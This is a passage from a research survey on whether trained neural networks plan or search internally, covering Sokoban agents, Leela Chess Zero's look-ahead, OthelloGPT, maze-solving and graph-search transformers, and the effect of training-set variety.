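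Taufeeque and colleagues tested the main parts of this account by interfering with them. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing back from the target hit a wall, retreated and turned another way. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the route no longer retreated and the network planned to push the box through the wall. In similar cases from 512 levels, the same intervention preserved the blocked route 85.1% of the time for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between "down" and "right" left both routes active.

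The extension weights encode where a box will be after each push, so they form part of a world model, and the network uses that information to build its plan. Four more DRC networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and extension weights.

Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers extend it to larger boards. The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. On a board of 40 by 40, its planned routes faded after 10 to 15 squares and it failed. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the routes lasted long enough for the network to solve the level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.) They also had to replace the network's output layer, which fits only the original board size.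 Memorised responses to small boards would be very unlikely to work on a board with 16 times the area.

This mechanism appears early in training. Bush and colleagues examined copies of their agent saved during the first 50 million training steps and found that it began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once probes could decode its plans well. This is a correlation, and general improvement might have caused both changes. But the timing fits what Taufeeque and colleagues saw in their own network's weights, where the suppression between directions developed rapidly between 10 and 19 million steps, within the first 1% of a two-billion-step run.

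### Evidence from other networks and games

The DRC's repeated ticks may make planning easier to learn, but they don't seem to be necessary. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a nine-layer version with one tick per move. They also trained a ResNet, which keeps no memory between moves. Its plans for box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth layer, and its plans for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth. Steering also changed its behaviour, but the added directions had to be four times as strong. In a different ResNet, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box pushes 50 moves ahead with about 80% accuracy.

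There is less evidence from other games. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of a plan for the rest of the episode, but they could read out which squares the agent would cross in the next 16 moves. These paths often led to a power pill or to a ghost that the agent could eat, and they changed more than the plans did in Sokoban. The researchers called the results preliminary and did not test whether changing the paths would change the agent's moves.

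*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied a much more open-ended task. Agents had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in a 96-by-96-square arena, of which they could see only a small window. They first explored in widening loops and later went straight back to places where they had found food. The researchers could predict where an agent would be 50 to 100 steps later from its network's activations. But in some experiments they had also trained the network to output its current position, which encourages it to represent locations. An agent that follows a regular round of feeding places would also be predictable, even if it never considered an alternative. By the standard of the Sokoban experiments, these results are evidence that the networks encode information about the future and possibly look ahead, but not that they plan.

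The Sokoban results firmly show that a network can learn to plan from one game with one goal. They can't show which feature of the game is responsible, because Sokoban combines varied levels, long solutions and permanent mistakes. Mini PacMan is only weak evidence that planning doesn't depend on permanent mistakes, because although a wrong turn there often just wastes time, some wrong turns lead into a ghost. To separate these influences, researchers have to change one and keep the rest fixed, as Guez and colleagues did with the number of training levels.

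### Is it search?

Researchers agree that the DRC forms plans and acts on them, but it is less clear whether it searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. They looked for a separate value attached to each plan and found none. The number of thinking steps a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

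Their later work makes that conclusion harder to defend. In the DRC, several routes grow at once, blocked ones shrink back, and stronger ones suppress weaker ones. If search means generating several courses of action and comparing or pruning them, the DRC searches. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and describe the path channels as something like a value function, because they spread information about success and failure along each route. They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, although whether it has a goal of its own is a separate question.

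The network's way of choosing between routes is crude, however. In one experiment, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to be complete, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter one. So the network doesn't seem to compare the routes' lengths directly, as a conventional search algorithm would. It favours whichever route connects first or most strongly, which under normal conditions is usually the shorter one because it takes fewer updates to build.

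Nobody has yet explained how the DRC coordinates several boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues could not say how it decides when to switch from one box to another, and moving an obstacle or the agent by a single square sometimes changed the plan for no apparent reason. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent never stopped trying to put two boxes on the same target. A search over complete solutions would have ruled that out. The network may search for a route for each box but use heuristics to decide which box goes to which target.

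## Does a chess network look ahead in a single pass?

The Sokoban network can work on a plan for several ticks and carry it over to its next move. The policy network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero processes each board in a single pass through its 15 layers and carries nothing over to the next turn. It has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network.

Jenner and colleagues studied this network without the engine's outer search, so any look-ahead they found had to come from the network itself. The network plays well without the search. On Lichess, an online chess site, a bot using only a slightly smaller version of the network reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, well below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

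### Learning from a search

The network learned chess from games played by the full engine, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains. In each position, the engine's search explored many continuations and returned most often to the moves that turned out well. The policy network learned to predict each move's share of the search's visits. If 600 of 800 visits went to a knight move, the target for that move was 75%.

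Look-ahead in this network would therefore be unprompted only in a limited sense. Nobody programmed it into the layers, and the network was trained on the search's visit counts, not on the lines the search explored. But the search produced those counts by looking ahead, so training a network to predict them from the board alone strongly encourages it to reproduce some of that work. The Sokoban agents learned only from a reward, so they are better evidence that a task can produce planning by itself. Leela is closer to a test of what happens when a component learns from a planner's output.

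Imitating a search is also different from learning to play without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) that the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search. For example, a sacrifice that needs several exact follow-up moves is safer for a player who will search again before each one.

### A knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues didn't expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they chose positions where rules of thumb were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the "third move" is the solver's second move.

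The researchers discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave one of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They needed to know which line to look for, so they kept only puzzles in which the large network gave each of those moves at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

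In one position, Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7, and White's queen stops it from going to g8. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black has to capture the knight with the pawn, which opens the h-file, and White moves a rook from d4 to h4 for checkmate. The first move loses a knight if it is judged only by its immediate result.

The researchers used activation patching to find where the network stores the information behind this choice. They first searched automatically for a small change to the board that would ruin the winning move for the large network but hardly affect the small network's preferences. In this puzzle, the altered board has a piece on h6, where it blocks the rook's check. They then ran the large network on the original puzzle, replacing its activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board.

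In the early layers, the replacement mattered most at h6, the only square where the two boards differ. In the late layers, it mattered most at g6, because the network calculates a move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends. In the middle layers, it surprisingly mattered most at h4, which is the same on both boards and plays no part in the knight's move. That square matters only because the rook will go there next.

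The same pattern held on average over the whole set of puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a change in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

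### Carrying information back from a later move

A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information moves from one to the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Leela's network has 360 heads.

One head, L12H12, stood out. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

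Other heads seem to compute the moves a piece could make from its future square. The researchers found 22 heads whose weights follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, except back to the square the rook came from. This should have left the network able to represent the move but not its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or at a random square, made little difference.

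Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to read the third move's target square from the network's activations, given the target square of the first. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network.

These experiments are good evidence of look-ahead, and the piece-head experiment suggests that the network also assesses the future move. But the effects varied widely. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. When the squares differ, the effects are weaker, and L12H12 no longer seems to carry information back in the same way. Jenner said in a podcast interview that some puzzles showed no effect at all (Filan 2024, *38.3*). The researchers also couldn't make the network choose a different move by adding directions from their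 probe, a method that worked for Bush and colleagues with the Sokoban agent. Subtracting the probe's direction often harmed the network's play, but so did other changes of a similar size.

### Up to seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked further along the same network's lines of play and found signs of the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. The signal is weaker for later moves. Probes predicted the seventh move's target square poorly, but better than probes on an untrained network did. Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

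Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice belongs to the set "112" because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In "123", all three land on different squares. L12H12 matters a lot in "112", but no single head matters much in "123". In some longer lines, L12H17 also becomes important, particularly when the line doesn't end in checkmate. L12H12 is more important in the longer lines that do.

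The same dependence appears later in the line. The fifth move's square has a strong effect if the fourth move captures on the third move's square, as in "11223", but almost none if the fifth move captures on the fourth move's square, as in "11233". L12H12 seems to respond to this arrangement of captures wherever it occurs in the line, so the network apparently reuses one mechanism for nearer and more distant moves. But the mechanism is specialised, since a general procedure for examining any line would not depend so much on where the captures happen.

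### One line or several?

The main experiments by Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle. The network might evaluate only the knight sacrifice and, if the sacrifice failed, play some safe move instead without comparing other lines.

There is some evidence that the network compares alternative moves. In a few puzzles where two different first moves both led to checkmate, Jenner and colleagues found that the network still rated the position as winning when they interfered with one of the moves, and that its rating fell only when they interfered with both. Jenner told Filan that they had tried this only briefly and had not found a good way to repeat it over many puzzles.

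Cruz ran a larger test on 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network compares where the two lines lead, because damaging its information about one should favour the other. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. Cruz also selected positions where the choice was nearly even, so we don't know how often this comparison happens in ordinary play.

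Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network called BT4. They broke its activity down into many small features and identified the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets shared 7% of their combined features. When the network was confident, the overlap fell below 2%, and features behind one move had little effect on those behind the other. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. It shows that the network handles several candidate moves at once, but not that it looks ahead, because two rules of thumb could also score two moves separately. The network's design also encourages this separation, since it calculates each move's score from that move's own squares.

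Any search the network does is probably specific to chess. In a blog post about the work, Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to contain a general search procedure that someone could redirect toward a different goal, though Jenner and colleagues did not look for one. Without an internal objective that could be changed in this way, the network would not be a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even if it compares lines of play.

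### Look-ahead or long patterns?

One commenter on that post argued that the network may only recognise patterns that span several moves. It could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, g8 is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that had learned all this would need information about h4, so patching h4 would harm its play even if it never looked ahead.

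The critic's main concern was generalisation. A player who looks ahead can find a checkmate unlike any they have seen by playing out the moves and inspecting the final position, whereas a network that relies on patterns must have seen something similar. To distinguish the two, the critic proposed training a network to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, with one type of checkmate removed from the second task. A network that looks ahead could still predict the missing type by combining its knowledge of the moves with its ability to recognise checkmate, but the critic expected the trained network to fail.

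Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a continuum. A network might learn the bishop's block only for a rook on h4, for any rook on the h-file, for any rook checkmate, or even for a rook that traps a queen. At some level of generality, the pattern becomes hard to distinguish from an algorithm. Jenner placed Leela in the middle, partly because the same attention heads work in many positions. Jenner expected the network to cope with the proposed test if the missing type was narrow, but was less sure about a broad type, such as every checkmate along the back rank.

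The critic then tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, which differ from ordinary games and have only one winning move. It found the right first move in slightly more than half of them. But it did better on longer checkmates than on shorter ones, while a player who calculates should find longer ones harder. The network also estimates its chance of winning. This estimate averaged about 40% on the checkmate problems it solved, regardless of the solution's length, and about 30% on those it failed to solve. If the network had found the checkmate by looking ahead, its estimate should have been close to 100%.

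Jenner thought these problems were so hard that the network often chose the right first move for superficial reasons. The original study tried to exclude such lucky guesses by removing any puzzle in which a weak network also found the move. On the remaining puzzles, patching the third move's target square lowered both the probability of the correct move and the network's estimated chance of winning, so the estimate did depend on the later move in those puzzles. The critic objected that this filter selects the puzzles on which the large network does well.

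The critic eventually accepted that the results were compatible with a mixture of look-ahead and pattern matching, with patterns accounting for most of the network's play. Jenner, in turn, accepted that look-ahead might account for only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Cruz later ran more experiments, but says they can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

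The disagreement is partly about definitions. Under the definition used here, a pattern that uses the fact that the rook will go to h4 counts as look-ahead, however narrow it is. Internal planning also requires the network to assess what happens after the rook gets there. The experiment with the piece heads suggests that the network does this, although a sufficiently detailed pattern would need much of the same information.

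*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found similarly mixed results for a different chess network, a transformer that had learned only by imitating moves. It followed the rules reliably in positions very unlike its training data. But in variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns, it adapted its strategy less well than engines that search. Against human players on Lichess, however, it was almost as good at Chess960 as at standard chess.

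### Solutions that the last layers override

A network can also look ahead and then play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the network's output stage. In one example, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a greedy capture, then to a check, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice.

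In other puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. About 87% involved a sacrifice. In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check.

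When the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these positions, they found similar signs of look-ahead. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Cutting the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Probes could read out the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of its winning chances was also higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

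The last layers seem to override the solution because they favour safety. Sandmann and colleagues scored each layer's preferred moves with measures from an older chess program, such as how exposed each king is. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers steered the second-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

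This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but it doesn't prove that the steering only uncovers solutions the network had already found. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also led the network to solve 34% of those it had not solved at any layer. Since most of these solutions involve sacrifices or direct attacks, pushing the network toward riskier moves might help even where it had not found a solution by looking ahead. With the steering, the network also failed 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, against 519 gained.

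The training target does not explain why the network fails on the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the training search on them, it gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits. The network had probably never been trained on such positions, and applied a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games.

Lin and colleagues found something similar in BT4, in a position where White's queen can give checkmate at once. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect, and Lin and colleagues traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a network did not work out the right one, which limits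 what any test that looks only at outputs can show.

### Quiet positions and sharp ones

Even within a single game with fixed rules and one goal, the signs of look-ahead are strong in some positions and missing in others. Jenner and colleagues studied only 2.5% of a collection that already consisted of puzzles. In a reply to a comment on the blog post, Jenner said the mechanisms were "much less prevalent in random states", but described this as anecdotal. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, where look-ahead may matter little.

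An experiment by Miłosz and colleagues also suggests that solving puzzles is a somewhat separate skill from normal play. They further trained a newer Leela network on puzzles alone. It improved more in tactics than any other version they tried, but lost about 260 rating points in normal play. A gap of that size gives the original network an expected score of about 82% against it.

The clearest evidence comes from sacrifices. A sacrifice gives up material now for a later benefit, so a rule based on the current position will usually reject it. This evidence fits the idea that how far ahead a benefit lies helps determine when a network looks ahead. It is only suggestive, because Jenner and colleagues' filter favoured sacrifices and the positions differ in many other ways.

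The absence of an effect is also hard to interpret. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that look-ahead always runs to some extent, because switching it off would be difficult for a network. In easy positions, rules of thumb may already settle the move, so removing the look-ahead changes nothing. If that is right, a chess network used only in quiet positions would still look ahead, but the look-ahead would be harder to detect. A network trained only on quiet positions might never develop look-ahead, but all the Leela networks in these studies learned from whole games.

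## What do networks learn on rule prediction, mazes and graphs?

Chess and Sokoban reward thinking ahead. Researchers have also trained small transformers on much simpler tasks, such as predicting the legal moves in a board game, writing out the path through a maze, or choosing the next step toward a goal in a directed graph. These tasks are simple enough that we can work out what a correct answer requires and compare that with what the network learned.

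### Legal moves in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In work first released in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of moves such as "D3, C5, F6". They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. The version that researchers usually study learned from games of random legal moves, so its best prediction gives every legal move equal probability. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version has 25 million parameters and predicts legal moves more than 99% of the time.

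The legal moves depend on where the discs are, and the network represents their positions. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes that could tell the current player's discs from the opponent's with over 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer onward, although linear probes could not reliably tell black discs from white ones. Changing the network's representation of whose discs were where also changed the moves it predicted.

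Singh and colleagues studied how the network computes legal moves from the board. For each neuron (a single unit within a layer), they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, these trees explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is "C1 is empty, D2 is the opponent's and E3 is mine", which makes C1 a legal move along a diagonal.

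The researchers then ablated the neurons whose rules matched a particular pattern. On the 48 squares they tested outside the middle of the board, the probability of the affected move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 7.9% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. So the rules describe part of what the network does, but other mechanisms must also contribute.

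None of this is evidence of planning. The board representation describes the current position, and the legal moves follow from that position and the rules. Because the training games are random, working out where a move might lead would not improve the predictions.

The network does encode some of the effects of moves. Singh and colleagues cite a neuron that becomes active when a player has just taken A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied. The neuron then marks discs in that row as the opponent's. This is part of a world model, but the network uses it to update the board after a move has been made, whereas a planner would apply it to moves that haven't been made yet.

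Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to test for longer-term planning by having seven language models produce two moves in a row. After training on the full set of random games, the models made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time when producing one move and 2.8% to 6.2% of the time when producing two. Even a perfect score would not have shown planning, because a model that makes two legal moves has to account for how the first changes the board but doesn't have to choose the first for the sake of the second.

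### Learning several sets of rules

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) broadened the task by training transformers on pairs of Othello-like games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the network has to predict moves without being told which game it is in.

The network represents most of the board in the same form for both games. Steering with a probe from one game changed the network's predictions in the other almost as well as steering with that game's own probe. A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 handles the squares on which the two games disagree.

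Chawla and colleagues could use this circuit to choose which game's rules the model followed. They looked at moves that were legal in only one of the two games. Without steering, 48% of the probability the model gave to these moves went to the ones legal in standard Othello. Steering the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 1%.

The result differed for a second variant, in which trapped discs disappear. Its games soon diverge from standard Othello, and only about 19 of 20 million random training games would still be ambiguous after ten moves. On longer ambiguous sequences, probes for standard Othello were about 99% accurate and those for the variant about 67%. The network had defaulted to standard Othello early and mostly stopped representing the variant's board.

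Adding rule sets gave the network a shared world model and a way to switch between rules. Chawla and colleagues didn't test for look-ahead, but the training still didn't reward it, because the network only had to predict the next legal move.

The study also shows that ordinary tests can easily miss a specialised mechanism. When the researchers ablated the switching circuit, the total probability on legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

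### Knowing a maze and searching it

A path through a maze has a destination, unlike a list of legal moves. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, a post announcing a project on maze-solving transformers, explains that mazes were chosen in order to study internal search. The networks receive a shuffled list of the open passages between squares, then the start and the target, and write out the path one square at a time.

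Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, compared two networks, one trained on mazes with forks and the other on plain corridors. In the network trained on forks, linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze from the activations at a single position, just before the path began. The researchers found no clear representation of this kind in the corridor network.

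This fits the idea that a network builds a world model when its decisions depend on one. But the network trained on forks also had about eight times as many parameters and a somewhat different training procedure, so the forks may not be the only cause of the difference.

The only real decision in a corridor is which direction to set off in when the start is somewhere in the middle. On new six-by-six corridor mazes, the corridor network got the first step right 71.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a randomly chosen later step. It had learned to follow a corridor much better than to find out where the corridor led.

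These experiments only read information from the networks, but Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) also changed it in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two networks that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, and isolated features in the activations that represented individual passages. Switching on the feature for a passage that didn't exist could make a network route its path through the wall, and did so in 35% of cases in one of the two networks. Adding a passage this way generally worked better than removing one.

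The maze representation therefore influences the path, but we can't infer from this how the network finds it. The network might explore several branches, trace one route back from the target, or follow a rule that usually picks the right turning. All three methods would respond to a new passage. To demonstrate search, researchers would need to find a partial route in the activations and change it without changing the layout, much as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

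### Working backward through a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of how a small transformer finds a path. The task used trees, in which every point except the root has one parent and no point has more than two children. The network received the tree's connections in shuffled order, along with a goal and the root, and had to write out the path from the root to the goal. It had six layers and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 points each, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

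A smaller tree shows the method:

```
        1
       / \
      2   3
     / \   \
    4   5   6
       / \
      7   8
```

Suppose the goal is 8. At the root, the network has to choose between 2 and 3, and nothing about either point indicates which is right. Searching down from the root could mean trying several branches, while searching up from 8 is easier because each point has only one parent.

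The first layer attaches each point's parent to it and copies the goal, 8, to the position where the network will write its answer. The second layer looks up the parent of 8 and adds 5 at that position. The third layer adds 2, the parent of 5, and the fourth adds 1, the root. The chain reached the root through 2, so the network writes 2. It then repeats the process from 2 to choose 5, and from 5 to choose 8.

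*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses the same task for a transformer that writes out its intermediate steps. This network also has to find the path from goal to root before it can give the path from root to goal.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested their explanation by swapping activations between trees. If the third layer only adds the point two steps above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same point in that place should work equally well. With these swaps, the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

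This method can climb at most five steps, because the first layer prepares the connections and each of the other five layers can climb one step. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other points in the tree at the same time. It stores these partial paths at input positions it no longer needs for anything else, such as commas.

If the full path is A–B–C–D–E–F–G, one position might hold D–E–F–G while another holds A–B–C–D. Both contain D, so a later layer can join them. When the researchers replaced the stored partial paths with those from other trees, performance was unaffected on paths of up to four steps, barely changed on five-step paths, and got worse on longer ones.

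When this also fails, the network falls back on a heuristic. It favours children of the current point that have children of their own, since a point without children is a dead end unless it is the goal. At point 2 in the small tree, the heuristic would favour 5 over 4. At the root it would not help, because 2 and 3 both have children.

The main mechanism is look-ahead, since the choice of node 2 depends on the later steps to 5 and 8. It is hardly search, because following parents upward never produces alternatives to compare. The Sokoban network, however, extends its plans from both ends and has to handle competing routes.

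### Searching a graph

In a general graph, a point can have several parents, so working backward can also lead to dead ends. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers on graphs with one-way connections and no loops. Given a start and a goal, a network had to name the next point on a path between them.

The measure of difficulty is look-ahead, which is how many steps ahead a network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If the correct path has six steps and the only wrong branch ends after two, the look-ahead is two, because following the wrong branch to its end is enough to rule it out.

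A network trained on suitable examples solved new graphs almost perfectly. It learned to store, for each point, a set of points that can be reached from it or that can reach it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double with every layer. On the line A→B→C→D→E, one layer might record that A leads to B and C leads to D, the next that A leads to C and C leads to E, and a third could combine those two sets to record that A leads to E.

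Saparov and colleagues found this procedure in almost all the examples they analysed from their best networks. It follows every branch at once and then selects one that reaches the goal, so it is much closer to search than the tree method is.

A task can therefore be very narrow and still produce search. This one has a single kind of question, a one-word answer and no opponent, and training corrects every answer immediately. The graphs and Othello games are both highly varied, so variety alone can't explain the difference. The need for several dependent steps can't explain it either, since keeping track of an Othello board also takes many. The steps in Othello lead from earlier moves to the present board, whereas those in a graph lead from the present point to a goal, and the right choice depends on them.

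### How far the layers can reach

A network that answers in a single pass can look only as far ahead as its layers allow. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) worked out what a carefully designed transformer could do on depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back to the last point with an untried branch.

Two layers are enough for ordinary depth-first search if the network writes out every move. With more layers, it can also check whether the goal is near before it chooses a branch. The first layer records the connections, and the second finds the points one step away. Each additional layer except the last doubles that distance, and the last layer chooses the move. Counting the step to the next point as well, a network with *k* layers can look ahead

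1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

steps, for *k* of at least 3. Climbing a tree at one step per layer, without joining partial paths, reaches only *k* − 1 steps.

| Layers *k* | One step per layer | Ma and Sojoudi's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 7 | 33 |

The formula describes a network that Ma and Sojoudi designed by hand. Each position in this network can draw on every other, whereas in most language models it can draw only on earlier ones. The network also checks only whether the goal is within reach, so it may choose a longer route than necessary. Ma and Sojoudi prove that an eight-layer transformer can look 33 steps ahead, but not that training would produce one. Their proof that training works covers only the two-layer version, with the first layer fixed and specially chosen examples.

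### When training fails to find the search

Experiments suggest a large gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. Saparov and colleagues first trained a network on simple random graphs, in which the look-ahead is usually one or two. It did badly on graphs that required more, even with look-aheads such as five that occasionally appeared in training. The network learned to search reliably only when the researchers made every look-ahead equally common and removed patterns that allowed shortcuts.

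Even then, a network trained on distances of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Doubling at every layer would have let it handle longer distances, but it often merged smaller sets than it could have because training never required larger ones.

Larger graphs were a more serious problem. The researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger did not reliably help. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone would probably not produce robust search, though they said much larger models might behave differently. Their networks were tiny and learned only this task, so the results are weak evidence about what today's large language models can do.

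Writing out intermediate steps reduces the number of layers a network needs, because the network can continue from what it has already written. With three layers, Saparov and colleagues' networks learned to write out a depth-first search on every graph size they tried, although larger graphs took more training. General-purpose language models can also depend heavily on written steps. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on five-by-five mazes described as lists of passages. The model solved 78% of them when it wrote out its reasoning, but almost none when it had to answer directly.

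Search of this kind may involve no look-ahead inside the network. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that moves one step at a time to find a goal in a tree it can't see. They proved that a small transformer can learn depth-first search in this setting from reward alone. After training on trees one and two levels deep, it could also search deeper ones.

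At each step, this network uses only its record of which branches it has tried and whether it has reached a dead end. It doesn't predict what lies down an untried branch. The agent as a whole does search, but through its moves, which an observer can see.

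## What changes when only the variety of training examples changes?

Othello, mazes and graphs differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which feature of a task leads a network to plan. But in some experiments, researchers have changed only how many different examples a network trains on.

### Fewer Sokoban levels

Guez and colleagues trained their DRC network on sets of 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 Sokoban levels. They also trained a reduced version with one layer and one tick per move instead of three of each. The two are similar in size, with 2.04 million parameters in the full network and 1.75 million in the reduced one, but the full network does about three times as much computation.

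The full network solved 99% of unseen levels after training on the largest set. Guez and colleagues show the solve rates for the smaller sets only as curves, but they do give figures for how well networks trained on 10,000 levels generalised. The full network's solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on training levels, and the reduced network's was 33.5 points lower. So the full network learned skills from 10,000 levels that mostly worked on new ones, while the reduced network depended much more on the levels it had practised. The results were very similar in Boxworld, the game of keys and locked boxes.

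The networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on those same levels than networks trained on larger sets, although they had fewer levels to memorise. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large set contains enough easy levels for an agent to start succeeding and work its way up to harder ones. This makes results from small sets hard to interpret, since a network might lack a plan because it never learned to play well.

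The experiment measured behaviour, not internal plans. Bush and colleagues found plans in an agent trained on the full set, and nobody seems to have repeated their tests on networks trained on fewer levels. The full network may have learned to plan from 10,000 levels, or only learned rules of thumb that work on most of them.

### Stored answers and a general method

We know more about the effect of variety in a much simpler problem, where researchers can calculate what a network that memorises would answer. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers up to 16 examples, each pairing an input *x* (a list of eight numbers) with an output *y*. The network had to predict each *y* from the examples before it. A hidden list of eight weights, *w*, connects the two:

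*y* = *w·x* + noise

Each *w* is one task. The researchers drew a fixed pool of tasks and used only those in training, but generated new inputs and noise every time.

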